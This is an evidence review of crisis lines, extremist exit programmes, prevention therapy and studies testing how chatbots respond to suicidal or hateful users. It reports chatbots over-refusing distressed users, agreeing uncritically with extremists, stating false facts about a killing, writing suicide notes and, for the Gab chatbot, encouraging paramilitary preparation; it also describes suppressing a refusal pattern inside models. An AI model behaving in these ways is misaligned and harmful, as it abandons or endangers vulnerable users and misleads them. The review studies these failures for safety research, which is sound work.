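Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Hoffberg and colleagues judged 80% of the studies in their review to be at high risk of bias, and about half had measured outcomes only during the call or at its end. Spahn and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them on crisis services by phone or text, and called the evidence for these services robust. But they did not formally assess the quality of the studies, several of which also appear in the earlier review. Agreement among before-and-after studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because regression to the mean pushes all their results in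 the same direction.

A moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people talked to one another was the only text service that did not clearly help. After using it, 35% felt better, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change. About one in eight said they had visited to look for suicide methods. Its users found acceptance and understanding, as chatbot users often do, but they were not talking to trained counsellors.

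Crisis lines probably relieve distress for many callers in the short term. The studies of the 988 launch are a better guide to their effect on deaths, though those studies have problems too.

### How an exit programme works

Programmes for extremists distinguish disengagement, which means giving up violent activity, from deradicalisation, which means giving up the beliefs that justify it. Many now use case management, in which staff tailor support to each person. Marsden and Lewis, of the University of St Andrews, divide the work into six stages: identifying a client, assessing them, planning support, delivering it, monitoring progress, and helping the client to leave.

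Programmes differ most in how they find people. EXIT-Deutschland waits for people who want to leave the far right to get in touch. The UK's Channel programme relies on referrals from teachers, police officers and others who are worried about someone. Police screen the referrals, and a panel chaired by the local council decides whether to offer support, which the person can decline. In the year to March 2023, there were 6,817 referrals to Prevent, the wider counter-radicalisation scheme, and 645 of them became Channel cases.

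Deradicalisation programmes often provide ordinary help. In Aarhus, Denmark, the police and the city council assign a mentor and may help with housing, schooling or a job. Exit Fryshuset in Stockholm, which employs former extremists, gives each client a contact person and works through phases of motivation, leaving the group, settling into a new life, reflection and stabilisation. Staff don't usually begin by attacking the person's ideology. Someone who has just left a violent group may be in danger from it and have no friends outside it, and arguing about doctrine doesn't help with either problem.

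*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) found no experiments or strong quasi-experiments that had tested whether such programmes work. It did find 47 studies of how staff put the programmes into practice. Staff worked best when they tailored support to the client, had relevant expertise and could build trust. Good cooperation between agencies also helped, while an excessive focus on risk, political pressure and short-term funding got in the way. Eight studies raised the concern that counter-terrorism law could undermine rehabilitation.

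Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, call trust, expertise and relationships crucial to running these programmes. This is plausible and fits what crisis-line callers say about their counsellors. But the evidence is about whether a programme runs well. No study in the review could rule out that a client who trusted a mentor completely would still return to violence.

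The review also leaves open whether programmes should be compulsory. Practitioners seem to prefer voluntary programmes, but find it hard to engage people who don't want to join. An assistant has an advantage here, since a user who tells it about a violent plan has already chosen to talk.

### Why exit programmes' success rates mislead

EXIT-Deutschland has reported that only about 3% of its clients return to extremism. This may well be true, but its clients had already decided to leave and had asked for help. Many people also leave extremist groups without any programme, as they grow older, fall out with other members or have children.

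Relapse is uncommon in some groups even without that kind of selection. In *Overblown*, Thomas Renard (2020) found that fewer than 5% of people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium went back to terrorist activity. Belgian jihadists and German neo-Nazis differ in many ways, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But the figures show that a low relapse rate is not evidence of a successful programme unless we know how many people would have relapsed without it.

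About 30 Aarhus residents had left to fight in Syria by the end of 2013, but only one or two left in 2014, and this drop made the city's programme famous. The programme may have caused part of the drop. But the people keenest to go had probably already gone, and by 2014 the news from Syria gave others good reasons to stay home. Numbers this small can also change sharply by chance.

Programmes also choose how to measure their own success. A client may stop attending because they have changed, become bored or learned what staff want to hear. The man who murdered the British MP David Amess in 2021 had been in Channel several years earlier, and officials had closed his case. A closed case is evidently a poor measure of safety, though one failure can't show that Channel does more harm than good. Lewis and colleagues found little agreement among practitioners about how to interpret changes in a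 client.

A few studies have used comparison groups. Webber and colleagues (2018), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, studied about 600 former members of the Tamil Tigers whom the Sri Lankan government had detained after the civil war. Over a year, those who received a full rehabilitation programme came to express less extreme views than those who received a minimal one. The researchers did not randomly assign detainees to the programmes, and detainees who hoped to go home had an obvious reason to give moderate answers.

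Studies of young people are no stronger. *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a 2025 review by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues of programmes for people up to 19, included 29 studies, only one of which met its standard for judging effectiveness. That study, Kolbe (2019), compared at-risk young people in a group programme with others who also received individual support at home. Those with the extra support were less likely to join a violent extremist group (odds ratio 0.181, 95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.896).

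If 20% of the young people without home support had joined such a group, that odds ratio would imply that about 4% of those with home support did so. Across the confidence interval, that figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%, so the benefit could be very large or too small to matter. The reviewers also judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. Since everyone in it attended the group programme, it can't show whether that programme was better than nothing. The result is still a reason to test individual support properly.

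Good trials are hard to run in this field because attacks are rare and officials are reluctant to leave a dangerous person in a control group. In their review, Lewis and colleagues add that researchers struggle to get data and to agree on what to measure. They also looked at earlier reviews of case management for other kinds of violence, where trials are easier, and found mixed results for both mentoring and intensive family-based therapy.

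### Writing to extremists online

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, ran a pilot that was closer to a chat with an assistant. *One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2015) describes how former extremists sent private Facebook messages to more than 150 people who appeared to support far-right or Islamist groups. Personal, non-judgemental messages tended to do better than confrontational ones. But the pilot was not a proper test of tone, because the senders chose their own and may have been friendlier to people who seemed approachable.

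ISD repeated the exercise on a larger scale. According to *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018), the senders wrote to more than 500 people and about a fifth replied. Roughly two thirds of those who replied exchanged at least five messages, and ISD saw signs of a positive effect in about a tenth of these longer conversations, equivalent to between 1% and 2% of the people contacted.

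Such a low figure does not necessarily mean the effort failed, since the messages came from strangers, cost little to send, and went mostly to people who had not asked for help. ISD's work shows that some committed extremists will talk to a person who disagrees with them, but not whether the conversations changed anyone's behaviour. ISD judged their effect mainly from the messages themselves. It had no comparison group and could not see whether a person who sounded doubtful online later left the movement or attacked someone.

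An assistant would not face the low reply rate, because its users write first. However, the senders could say they had once held the same beliefs and given them up, which a chatbot can't honestly say.

### Treating people who fear they will abuse a child

Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld offers free, confidential therapy to people who are sexually attracted to children and want help to avoid offending. Its name means "dark field", a term for crimes the authorities never learn about. Sexologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin launched it in 2005 with a public advertising campaign.

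Beier and colleagues (2015), in *The German Dunkelfeld Project*, reported that 319 people had expressed interest in the project by 2011. They compared 53 men who had completed about a year of cognitive behavioural therapy with 22 on the waiting list. The treated men reported fewer emotional problems, fewer beliefs that excuse abuse and better control of their sexual behaviour than before. The waiting men showed no significant change, and the researchers took this as a sign that the therapy worked.

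Mokros and Banse (2019) challenged that conclusion in *The "Dunkelfeld" Project for Self-Identified Pedophiles*. Beier's team had tested whether each group changed, but they needed to test whether one group changed more than the other. Because the groups differed so much in size, the same improvement could be statistically significant in one and not in the other. If both had improved by 0.35 standard deviations, for example, the change would be significant among 53 people (p ≈ .01) but not among 22 (p ≈ .12), and readers could wrongly conclude that the therapy had made a difference. When Mokros and Banse compared the groups directly, using the published figures, they found no significant effect of treatment.

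The reanalysis doesn't prove that the therapy is useless, because the comparison group had only 22 people and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also didn't assign men to treatment at random, and they relied on the men's own reports. A man who has spent a year in therapy knows which answers his therapist hopes for and may be ashamed to admit that he has offended again. The randomised trial of Prevent It, the online course for people who view abuse material, is better evidence that treatment can change behaviour, although the effect was small.

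Dunkelfeld's clearest achievement is that hundreds of people came forward, many of them unknown to the police. Confidentiality probably made this possible, since German law does not require therapists to report past abuse. But confidentiality has a serious drawback when a client is still a danger to a particular child, because therapists may have to rely on persuading him to keep away.

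## Experiments in which a chatbot talks with people about harmful beliefs or urges

Arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory is hard, partly because few people can answer every claim a believer brings up. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that participants believed a conspiracy theory less after a brief conversation in which a language model argued against it, and that the change lasted. Later versions of the experiment suggested that the model's facts and evidence accounted for most of the effect, and the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This is relevant to harmful intent because people sometimes justify violence with false beliefs about its target.

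### Arguing with believers after an assassination

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in the days after two attacks on American political figures, when facts were scarce. The larger experiment began six days after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It included 1,042 American adults who held a conspiracy theory about the killing. The researchers randomly assigned 530 of them to a conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory. Another 255 read a list of 15 sourced facts about the killing, and 257 debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

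Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Belief fell by 7.5 points more among those who argued with the model about the killing than among those who debated pets, and by 6.5 points more than among those who read the list (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.5). Reading the list therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than debating pets did. This is mildly encouraging for engagement, since a referral given in place of a reply is also a fixed text that isn't tailored to what the person said.

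The earlier experiment took place after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on evidence and more on open questions and urging caution, and belief fell by about as much (7.0 points). The researchers did not randomise these tactics, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

The effect was modest. Conspiracy beliefs about Kirk's death averaged about 63 out of 100, so a fall of seven points would leave a typical participant still leaning towards the theory. A month later, 872 participants answered questions about a more recent mass shooting, and those who had argued with the model were no less inclined to see a conspiracy in it. In 34 conversations, seven of them with people in the main analysis, the model wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, although its instructions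 contained the facts. A user with a grievance about a real killing might take such a mistake as proof of a cover-up.

The debunking conversation had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Participants rated whether their own side was justified in using violence, and whether it was acceptable to threaten or harass opponents. The average score was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking conversation, 9.9 after the list and 12.0 after the debate about pets. Costello and colleagues point out that scores started so low that they had little room to fall.

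A group's average can also barely move when the few people who matter most change a lot. Suppose 5% of a group would have scored 80, and the conversation brought them down to 40. The group's average would fall by two points, and a gap of about that size between two of the actual groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show whether the conversation would make a violent person less violent.

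It wasn't designed to. The participants were volunteers from an online research platform, and the researchers did not look for anyone who was planning violence. Some violent plans also don't depend on a false belief that a model could correct. A man who wants to kill a former partner may have his facts right. (Researchers have also tested models on simulated extremists, but a simulated person has no beliefs to change.)

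Another experiment by Costello's group found that language models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories, so engagement could be dangerous. An ordinary assistant lacks the debunking model's instructions to disagree, and its training may favour agreement.

### A warning and an offer of help

From March 2022, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for words associated with child sexual abuse material saw the reThink chatbot as well as the warning the site already showed. The chatbot offered to connect them with Stop It Now, an anonymous service that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs for people worried about their sexual interest in children. It chose from prepared answers and did not use generative AI. About 80% of those who interacted with it only pressed buttons.

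In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues counted how many people took up the offer. By the end of August 2023, the site had displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times. Users had asked it for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times. The helpline identified 46 people who seemed to have come because of the chatbot or the warning, or about one for every 60,000 displays. They made at least 68 contacts.

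The true rate per person is higher, because many people saw the chatbot repeatedly and some callers may not have mentioned it. But not all of the 46 wanted help. Some were panicking about the police, and others wanted staff to remove the warning so they could keep browsing. The helpline was also closed when use of the chatbot peaked, at around 10 p.m. It closed at 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and earlier on Fridays, and it did not open on weekends.

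Flagged searches became less common, and a four-week interruption gives some idea of the chatbot's part in that:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only (chatbot switched off) | 0.088% |

The share was about 8% lower in July 2022, with the chatbot, than in July 2023, without it. This is the best evidence that the chatbot itself discouraged some searches, but it compares single months in different years, and the partners had changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before they switched the chatbot off. Something other than the chatbot also lowered the share, because it fell by 13% between the two Julys without a chatbot. When the chatbot came back in August 2023, the share did not differ significantly from its level in the original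 warning-only period.

The evaluation provides even weaker evidence about the warning, since the researchers had no data from before it appeared. They found that 82% of the browsing sessions with a warning had only one, and took this as a sign that people had stopped. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have searched only once anyway. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have gone to another website. The data also tracked browsers rather than individuals, so one person with two devices counted as two people.

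The researchers could read only 132 conversations, and about half of the typed ones went badly. Many users swore at the chatbot or insisted they had done nothing wrong. One user asked why they liked young girls, which prepared answers handle poorly. A generative model could answer that question properly but might also say something harmful. Scanlan and colleagues would prefer to let users move directly from the chatbot to a live chat with a person.

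One reason so few people accepted help may be that the chatbot interrupted them while they were doing something else, whereas people in Prevent It, an online therapy for those who view such material, had chosen to enrol. A user who tells an assistant, unprompted, that they are afraid of what they might do is more like the people in Prevent It. A user who asks for illegal material is more like the people the chatbot interrupted, and few of these users are likely to follow a link to help.

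### Therapy chatbots and suicidal users

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, the first generative AI therapy chatbot to go through a clinical trial. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes how Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Researchers usually regard a fall of five points as meaningful for a patient. The Therabot group's average fall was larger than that, but the difference between the groups was only 3.5 points, and a waiting list is a weak comparison.

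The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for "active suicidality", according to a copy of its registry entry, Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. That wording could still admit someone who had suicidal thoughts but was not in treatment for them, and such thoughts did come up. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) explains that Therabot responded to signs of suicidal ideation by prompting the user to call 911 or a crisis line.

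Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, and Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment* gives expressions of suicidal ideation as an example. They corrected the chatbot another 13 times, for instance when it had given medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every thousand messages. At the same rate per user, a service with a million similar users would have needed over 260,000 interventions in the same period. The trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff, so it can't show how the chatbot would have done alone.

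Randomised chatbot trials with suicidality as a main outcome are hard to find, even among those published in 2026. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Including ChatGPT is useful because many people already confide in it, but the trial measured depression, anxiety and well-being.

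*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) did not exclude suicidal people, though it had no control group. The study recruited adults online to use a wellness chatbot called Sona. An initial questionnaire asked about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. In the second phase, which took only people with some symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650 participants (20.5%) reported such thoughts. A separate language model also checked each conversation after it ended and sent an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others.

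Over 30 days, 172 participants set off 284 alerts, 50 of them by saying something to Sona. Clinicians first tried to contact them after an average of 11.5 minutes but reached only 73 of the 172 (42%). They completed 71 suicide risk assessments, of which 30 were negative and only one found that the person was currently thinking of suicide.

Clinicians had failed to reach that person by telephone, email or text message after an alert at the start of the study. A second alert followed a month later, and this time the person replied to a text and described a concrete plan, but declined to write a safety plan. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, which police carried out. The person told the officers they did not intend to die, and they did not go to hospital. Nobody can know whether the visit prevented a death.

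Of the 133 participants who reported suicidal thoughts at the start, 83 answered the questionnaire again after 30 days, and 45 of those no longer had such thoughts. Regression to the mean could explain much of this improvement, and the 50 who did not answer again may have been doing worse.

Of the 99 participants whom clinicians never reached, 55 kept talking to Sona. As Glasner and colleagues say, this doesn't show that they were safe. But if the chatbot had stopped responding after raising the alarm, these people would have lost a source of support they were still using. An assistant therefore still needs to respond well after it alerts a human.

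Seven participants who had set off alerts later gave interviews. They generally appreciated hearing from a human, but several were surprised by the call even though the app had warned them. One suggested a separate sign-up page explaining that someone might call. Clear notice seems fair to users, although it might lead some to say less.

### The missing experiment

These studies show that some people will discuss dangerous beliefs and suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, and that many are a little better off afterwards. They support letting an assistant keep talking, at least when it withholds practical help with causing harm. But they don't show that engaging is safer than refusing, because none compared the two.

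Nobody appears to have published an experiment directly comparing supportive replies with bare refusals for users who disclose harmful intent. In such an experiment, researchers would randomly assign these users to one type of reply, then follow both groups and compare their suicidal thoughts, use of services and any harm they did.

Consent is one obstacle to a study comparing engagement with refusal. A person in crisis is poorly placed to consent to a possible refusal, and carefully explaining the study to them would itself be a form of engagement. Researchers would also have to monitor both groups and step in when someone was in danger, as the staff behind Therabot and Sona did. The more often they stepped in, the less the refusal group's experience would resemble a refusal. Consent is a bigger problem when users express violent intent, because the possible victim has not agreed to the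 study.

Ethics committees allow researchers to randomise suicidal people between two acceptable messages. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, did this on the website of the Dutch national helpline with 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact it. The website asked them why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Half then received a message that addressed their reason, and half received the usual advice.

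Of those who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second used a link to the helpline, so the tailored message had no clear effect (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). It did make people rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the site's suicide self-test go on to the helpline's contact page. The question about reasons may have encouraged people in both groups to use the link, but they had also volunteered for a study whose last page made them choose between the helpline and the exit. A future trial could test the question's effect by leaving it out for some participants.

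An earlier trial came closer to an assistant's situation. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) tested an automated message meant to increase the use of crisis services among users of Koko, a mental health app. According to a registry summary, *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, the app randomised people when they opened it, so nobody had to stop for this in the middle of a crisis, and the study included them only if software later flagged one of their posts as a sign of crisis.

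An AI company could randomly assign suicidal users to one of two acceptable replies. Both would link to a crisis line, but only one would ask about the user's safety. If 10% of one group opened the link and 12% of the other did, a trial would need about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a widely used assistant could recruit that many quickly. Clicks are a weak measure of safety, though, so the company should also ask willing users about suicidal thoughts a day and a month later. In a trial with users who express violent intent, the company could include only those whose messages fell below its threshold for reporting, so that random assignment never delayed a warning to someone in danger.

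This trial would compare a longer response with a shorter one, both kinder than a bare refusal. A company whose model still gives bare refusals could come closer to the missing experiment when it replaces them. If it can't switch all users to the new reply at once, it could choose at random who gets it first. This would give the company a fair comparison for a few weeks without treating anyone worse than before.

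Researchers outside the companies could study a milder version with people who are in no danger. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, describe free software that places a chatbot inside an online survey and lets researchers give it different instructions for different groups. Volunteers could tell the chatbot about a quarrel that still makes them angry, and it would either respond or refuse to discuss it. The researchers could then ask the volunteers whether they would confide in a chatbot, or in a friend, next time. The answers would help test the claim that refusal teaches people to keep quiet, although someone turned away over a quarrel has much less at stake than someone who has just admitted wanting to die.

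## Tests of how chatbots respond to simulated users

Anyone can test a chatbot by sending it the same suicidal message many times and scoring the replies. In 2025, researchers at RAND asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. Their answers were in line with the ratings for the safest and most dangerous questions but were inconsistent for those in between.

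Other tests showed a similar weakness. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed 29 papers and found that chatbots did worst when a disclosure was ambiguous or the risk was moderate. The chatbots were generally good at empathy, and few of their replies were overtly harmful under ordinary conditions. But they did not ask about risk unprompted, and they often took several turns to suggest a crisis line or professional help. None spontaneously suggested putting lethal means out of reach, although the evidence for doing so is among the strongest in suicide prevention. ChatGPT and Claude did better than open models and many companion apps. The review's search ended in December 2025, and companies replace their models often, so its rankings are less useful than its list of common faults.

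### Fewer refusals, more faults

*Risk and Refusal*, an October 2026 study by Goel and colleagues, is the most directly relevant to whether a model should engage or refuse. The researchers gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from a self-harm dataset, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm. Most of the models were small, and none was among the most capable available.

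Each model answered every post under four conditions. In the first, it saw only the post and a request to respond kindly and helpfully. In the second, it also received a label. For Reddit posts, the label listed suicidal themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, and for the other posts it said "self-harm". In the third, it received a protocol that clinicians had helped write, and in the fourth, it received both the label and the protocol. This design separates the effect of telling a model what a post is about from the effect of telling it how to reply.

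The researchers collected more than 100,000 replies, too many for clinicians to read, so another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored them. It was not told which model or condition had produced each reply. It first classified whether the reply was a refusal, a category that included sympathy so generic that it would fit almost any post. It then checked the reply for 29 possible faults, including missed signs of danger, wrong information and agreement with harmful beliefs.

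The table shows the results for four of the models on the Reddit posts. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with at least one fault, followed by the percentage of replies that were refusals.

| Model | Post alone | With label | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 49.3 / 21.5 | 59.4 / 18.6 | 5.2 / 10.7 | 3.0 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 55.5 / 12.9 | 71.8 / 1.2 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 2.7 / 0.1 |
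| MedGemma-1.5-4B (Google) | 63.9 / 0.7 | 62.6 / 0.5 | 5.0 / 0.3 | 3.3 / 0.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | 17.8 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 0.3 |

When the models were given only the post, just a few refused often. Phi-4-mini refused between 20.9% and 28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B between 9.5% and 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini refused up to 7.0%, and the other five never reached 3%. Faulty replies were much more widespread. MedGemma, which Google trained for medical uses, had the highest share of them. Most of its faults were inattention, such as missing signs that the writer was in danger. It almost never refused a Reddit post, so a company that measured only refusals would have ranked it among the safest of the eight models.

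Labelling the posts reduced refusals in the models that had refused most, but it did not reliably improve their answers. On the Reddit posts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Gemma-3-27B did worst on the posts from X, where the label raised the share of its replies with wrong information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included suggesting dubious or irrelevant support services and advising users to seek emergency help when the post did not call for it.

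The label did help some models on the other two datasets. On the self-harm dataset, for example, MedGemma's faulty replies fell from 45.8% to 26.1%. The results on Reddit may have been poor partly because the prompt also told models not to mention the labels explicitly. That instruction could easily lead a model to avoid mentioning suicide, and the judge would then mark the model as inattentive. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test the labels without that instruction.

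The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three datasets), and it reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Both exceptions were on the posts from X, where Gemini-3.8-Flash hardly changed. When the label was added, the share of faulty replies fell significantly in all 24 comparisons, to between 1.9% and 6.6%. Phi-4-mini gained most from the combination, probably because with the protocol alone it had to infer how serious each post was.

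Some of this improvement comes from the protocol's similarity to the marking scheme. The protocol told models to acknowledge the danger, check on the person's safety and mention a crisis line, and the judge penalised replies that missed the danger. For the most serious posts, the protocol also ruled out general advice, which removed the risk of giving bad advice. These instructions may well be good, but the test involved only one reply to each post, so it can't show how the protocol would work on someone who has already turned down the crisis line twice. Getting the same short reply a third time could feel a lot like a refusal to that person.

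### Why a model refuses someone in distress

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a message about wanting to die contains many of the same words as a request for help with dying. Goel and colleagues examined the models' internal workings to find the cause of their over-refusal.

The researchers first identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of ordinary harmful requests, using examples that excluded suicide and self-harm. In the two models that refused most, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pattern predicted which distressed posts the model would refuse. When the researchers suppressed it, refusals of those posts fell sharply, which is good evidence that the pattern helps to cause them. Two different judgements inside a model could lead to the same refusal, so this result does not show that the models mistake a disclosure for a harmful request.

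Suppressing the pattern did not produce good replies. The share of faulty replies rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. In all six, the models became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm. On the Reddit posts chosen for this test, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B went from naming the risk in 73.7% of its replies to 52.6%, while its faulty replies rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. (About half the posts were ones the model had originally refused, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.)

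The researchers also did the reverse, restoring the pattern in Phi-4-mini while it followed the protocol. Its refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of its replies had a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. The protocol must therefore have improved the replies in some way besides making the model less inclined to refuse.

Training a model to refuse less is a poor way to fix over-refusal. It could weaken the refusals that block operational help, since the same mechanism underlies both, and it would not teach the model what to say to the person instead. Goel and colleagues want refusal to depend on what a user asks for, not on the subject of suicide alone. That seems right, although the evidence on the mechanism comes from two small models, and larger ones may work differently.

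### What goes wrong in longer conversations

Testing whether a model will keep engaging with a user requires more than one reply. Judd and colleagues had therapists play clients in seven-turn conversations. OLMo-2-32b offered fewer invitations to keep talking as the clients disclosed more risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers used five different orders of disclosure so that no single sequence would determine the results.

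If the seventh disclosure was past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%). The type of disclosure also strongly affected the rest of the reply. On the first turn, the model had an 85% chance of naming the risk if the client disclosed past self-injury, compared with 27% for past suicidal thoughts. It was also far more likely to give the name or number of a service if the client disclosed a suicide attempt than if they disclosed hopelessness, so a person who feels hopeless but has never harmed themselves might get little from this model except sympathy.

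Judd and colleagues describe the change over the seven turns as withdrawal in response to risk. But every turn added a disclosure, so the study can't separate the effect of hearing more about suicide from the effect of a longer conversation. The model might also offer fewer invitations by the seventh turn of a conversation about a harmless topic, such as gardening. Seven-turn conversations with a single disclosure would have settled the question. The client gets no invitation in either case, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

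VERA-MH, a free benchmark, uses one language model to play the user and another to score the chatbot, because having therapists do both is too slow for a company that wants to test each new version of a model. Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the benchmark's scores with clinicians' scores in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3, and three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety.

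The chatbots nearly always detected signs of risk, with clinicians recording a missed risk in only 1.5% of their ratings on that point. But in 53.3% of ratings, clinicians marked the chatbot as potentially harmful because it had not checked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. That is close to the failure rate of helpers in the old American crisis-line study, though the two studies used different criteria.

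The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the automated judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, which means it disagreed with the majority about a fifth as often as it would have by chance. That is good enough to compare chatbots but less reassuring for catching dangerous replies, because the judge missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated potentially harmful, depending on which model did the judging.

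When two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. If experienced clinicians can rate the same conversation so differently, a small difference between two chatbots' scores means little. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, a mental health company that helped create the benchmark, so independent validation would be useful.

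A larger test suggests newer models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study*, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes, suicide-related fiction and other tasks, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

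Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note they asked for. This is mild progress, because older models were more likely to supply the harmful part without expressing concern. But mixed replies make checklists less reliable. A reply can get nearly full marks for its concern while giving the user what they wanted for the act, so a test has to score help with the task separately from care for the person.

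### Tests with users who express violent intent

Scoring refusal separately from discouragement also matters when the danger is to someone else. *Killer Apps*, a test that OpenAI objected to, scored ten chatbots on refusing to help with an attack and, separately, on discouraging it. A chatbot that says only that it can't assist has refused, but it has given the user no reason to reconsider. A single safety score would not distinguish it from a chatbot that refused and then tried to talk the user out of the plan.

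*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, July 2026) examined an earlier stage, when users voice hatred and may be starting to think about acting on it. The study, conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered ten systems: six mainstream assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI), three companion apps (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

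Two analysts played users who were hostile to Jews, women or migrants. Some were curious, some already held extreme views, and some wanted to act on them. Each conversation ran for up to ten messages. The first two were fixed, and the analysts chose most of the rest. They collected about 1,800 replies and scored each for risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

Arya's average score was 4.2, and 162 of its 180 replies were high-risk (a score of 4 or 5). About one in 30 replies from the other nine systems was high-risk. Of those nine, Nomi and Replika had the highest average scores (2.2) and Claude had the lowest (1.1). Even Arya argued against violence, but the analysts marked 29 replies, nearly all of them Arya's, as encouraging paramilitary preparation.

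The nine mainstream systems disengaged or ended the conversation in only about 2% of their replies, and agreed uncritically with the user in about 20%. This suggests that uncritical agreement is a greater concern than assistants abandoning users with extreme views. Some systems also tended to avoid the subject. For example, Replika replied "OMG thank you for getting me these jeans!" when an analyst accused Jews of complicity in crimes.

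Refusals also did not always last. After a reply in which a mainstream system declined to continue, its next reply agreed uncritically with the user 38% of the time. There were only 34 such refusals, so this could be a fluke, but a refusal protects nobody if the user can get agreement by sending another message. Replies that challenged the user had lower risk scores (1.2 to 1.4) than replies that disengaged (1.6). This comparison is of limited use because the scale reserved its best score for replies that were factual or discouraged harm, so a bare refusal was likely to score worse whatever its effect on a person.

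An assistant can evidently sympathise with a person's anger without accepting their explanation of who is to blame. The analysts found emotional validation, such as acknowledging that a user felt lonely, in 39% of replies that offered counterarguments and 31% of shorter replies that firmly challenged the user. ChatGPT validated feelings in 43% of its replies and had a low average risk score of 1.4, while Nomi did so in 16% and scored 2.2.

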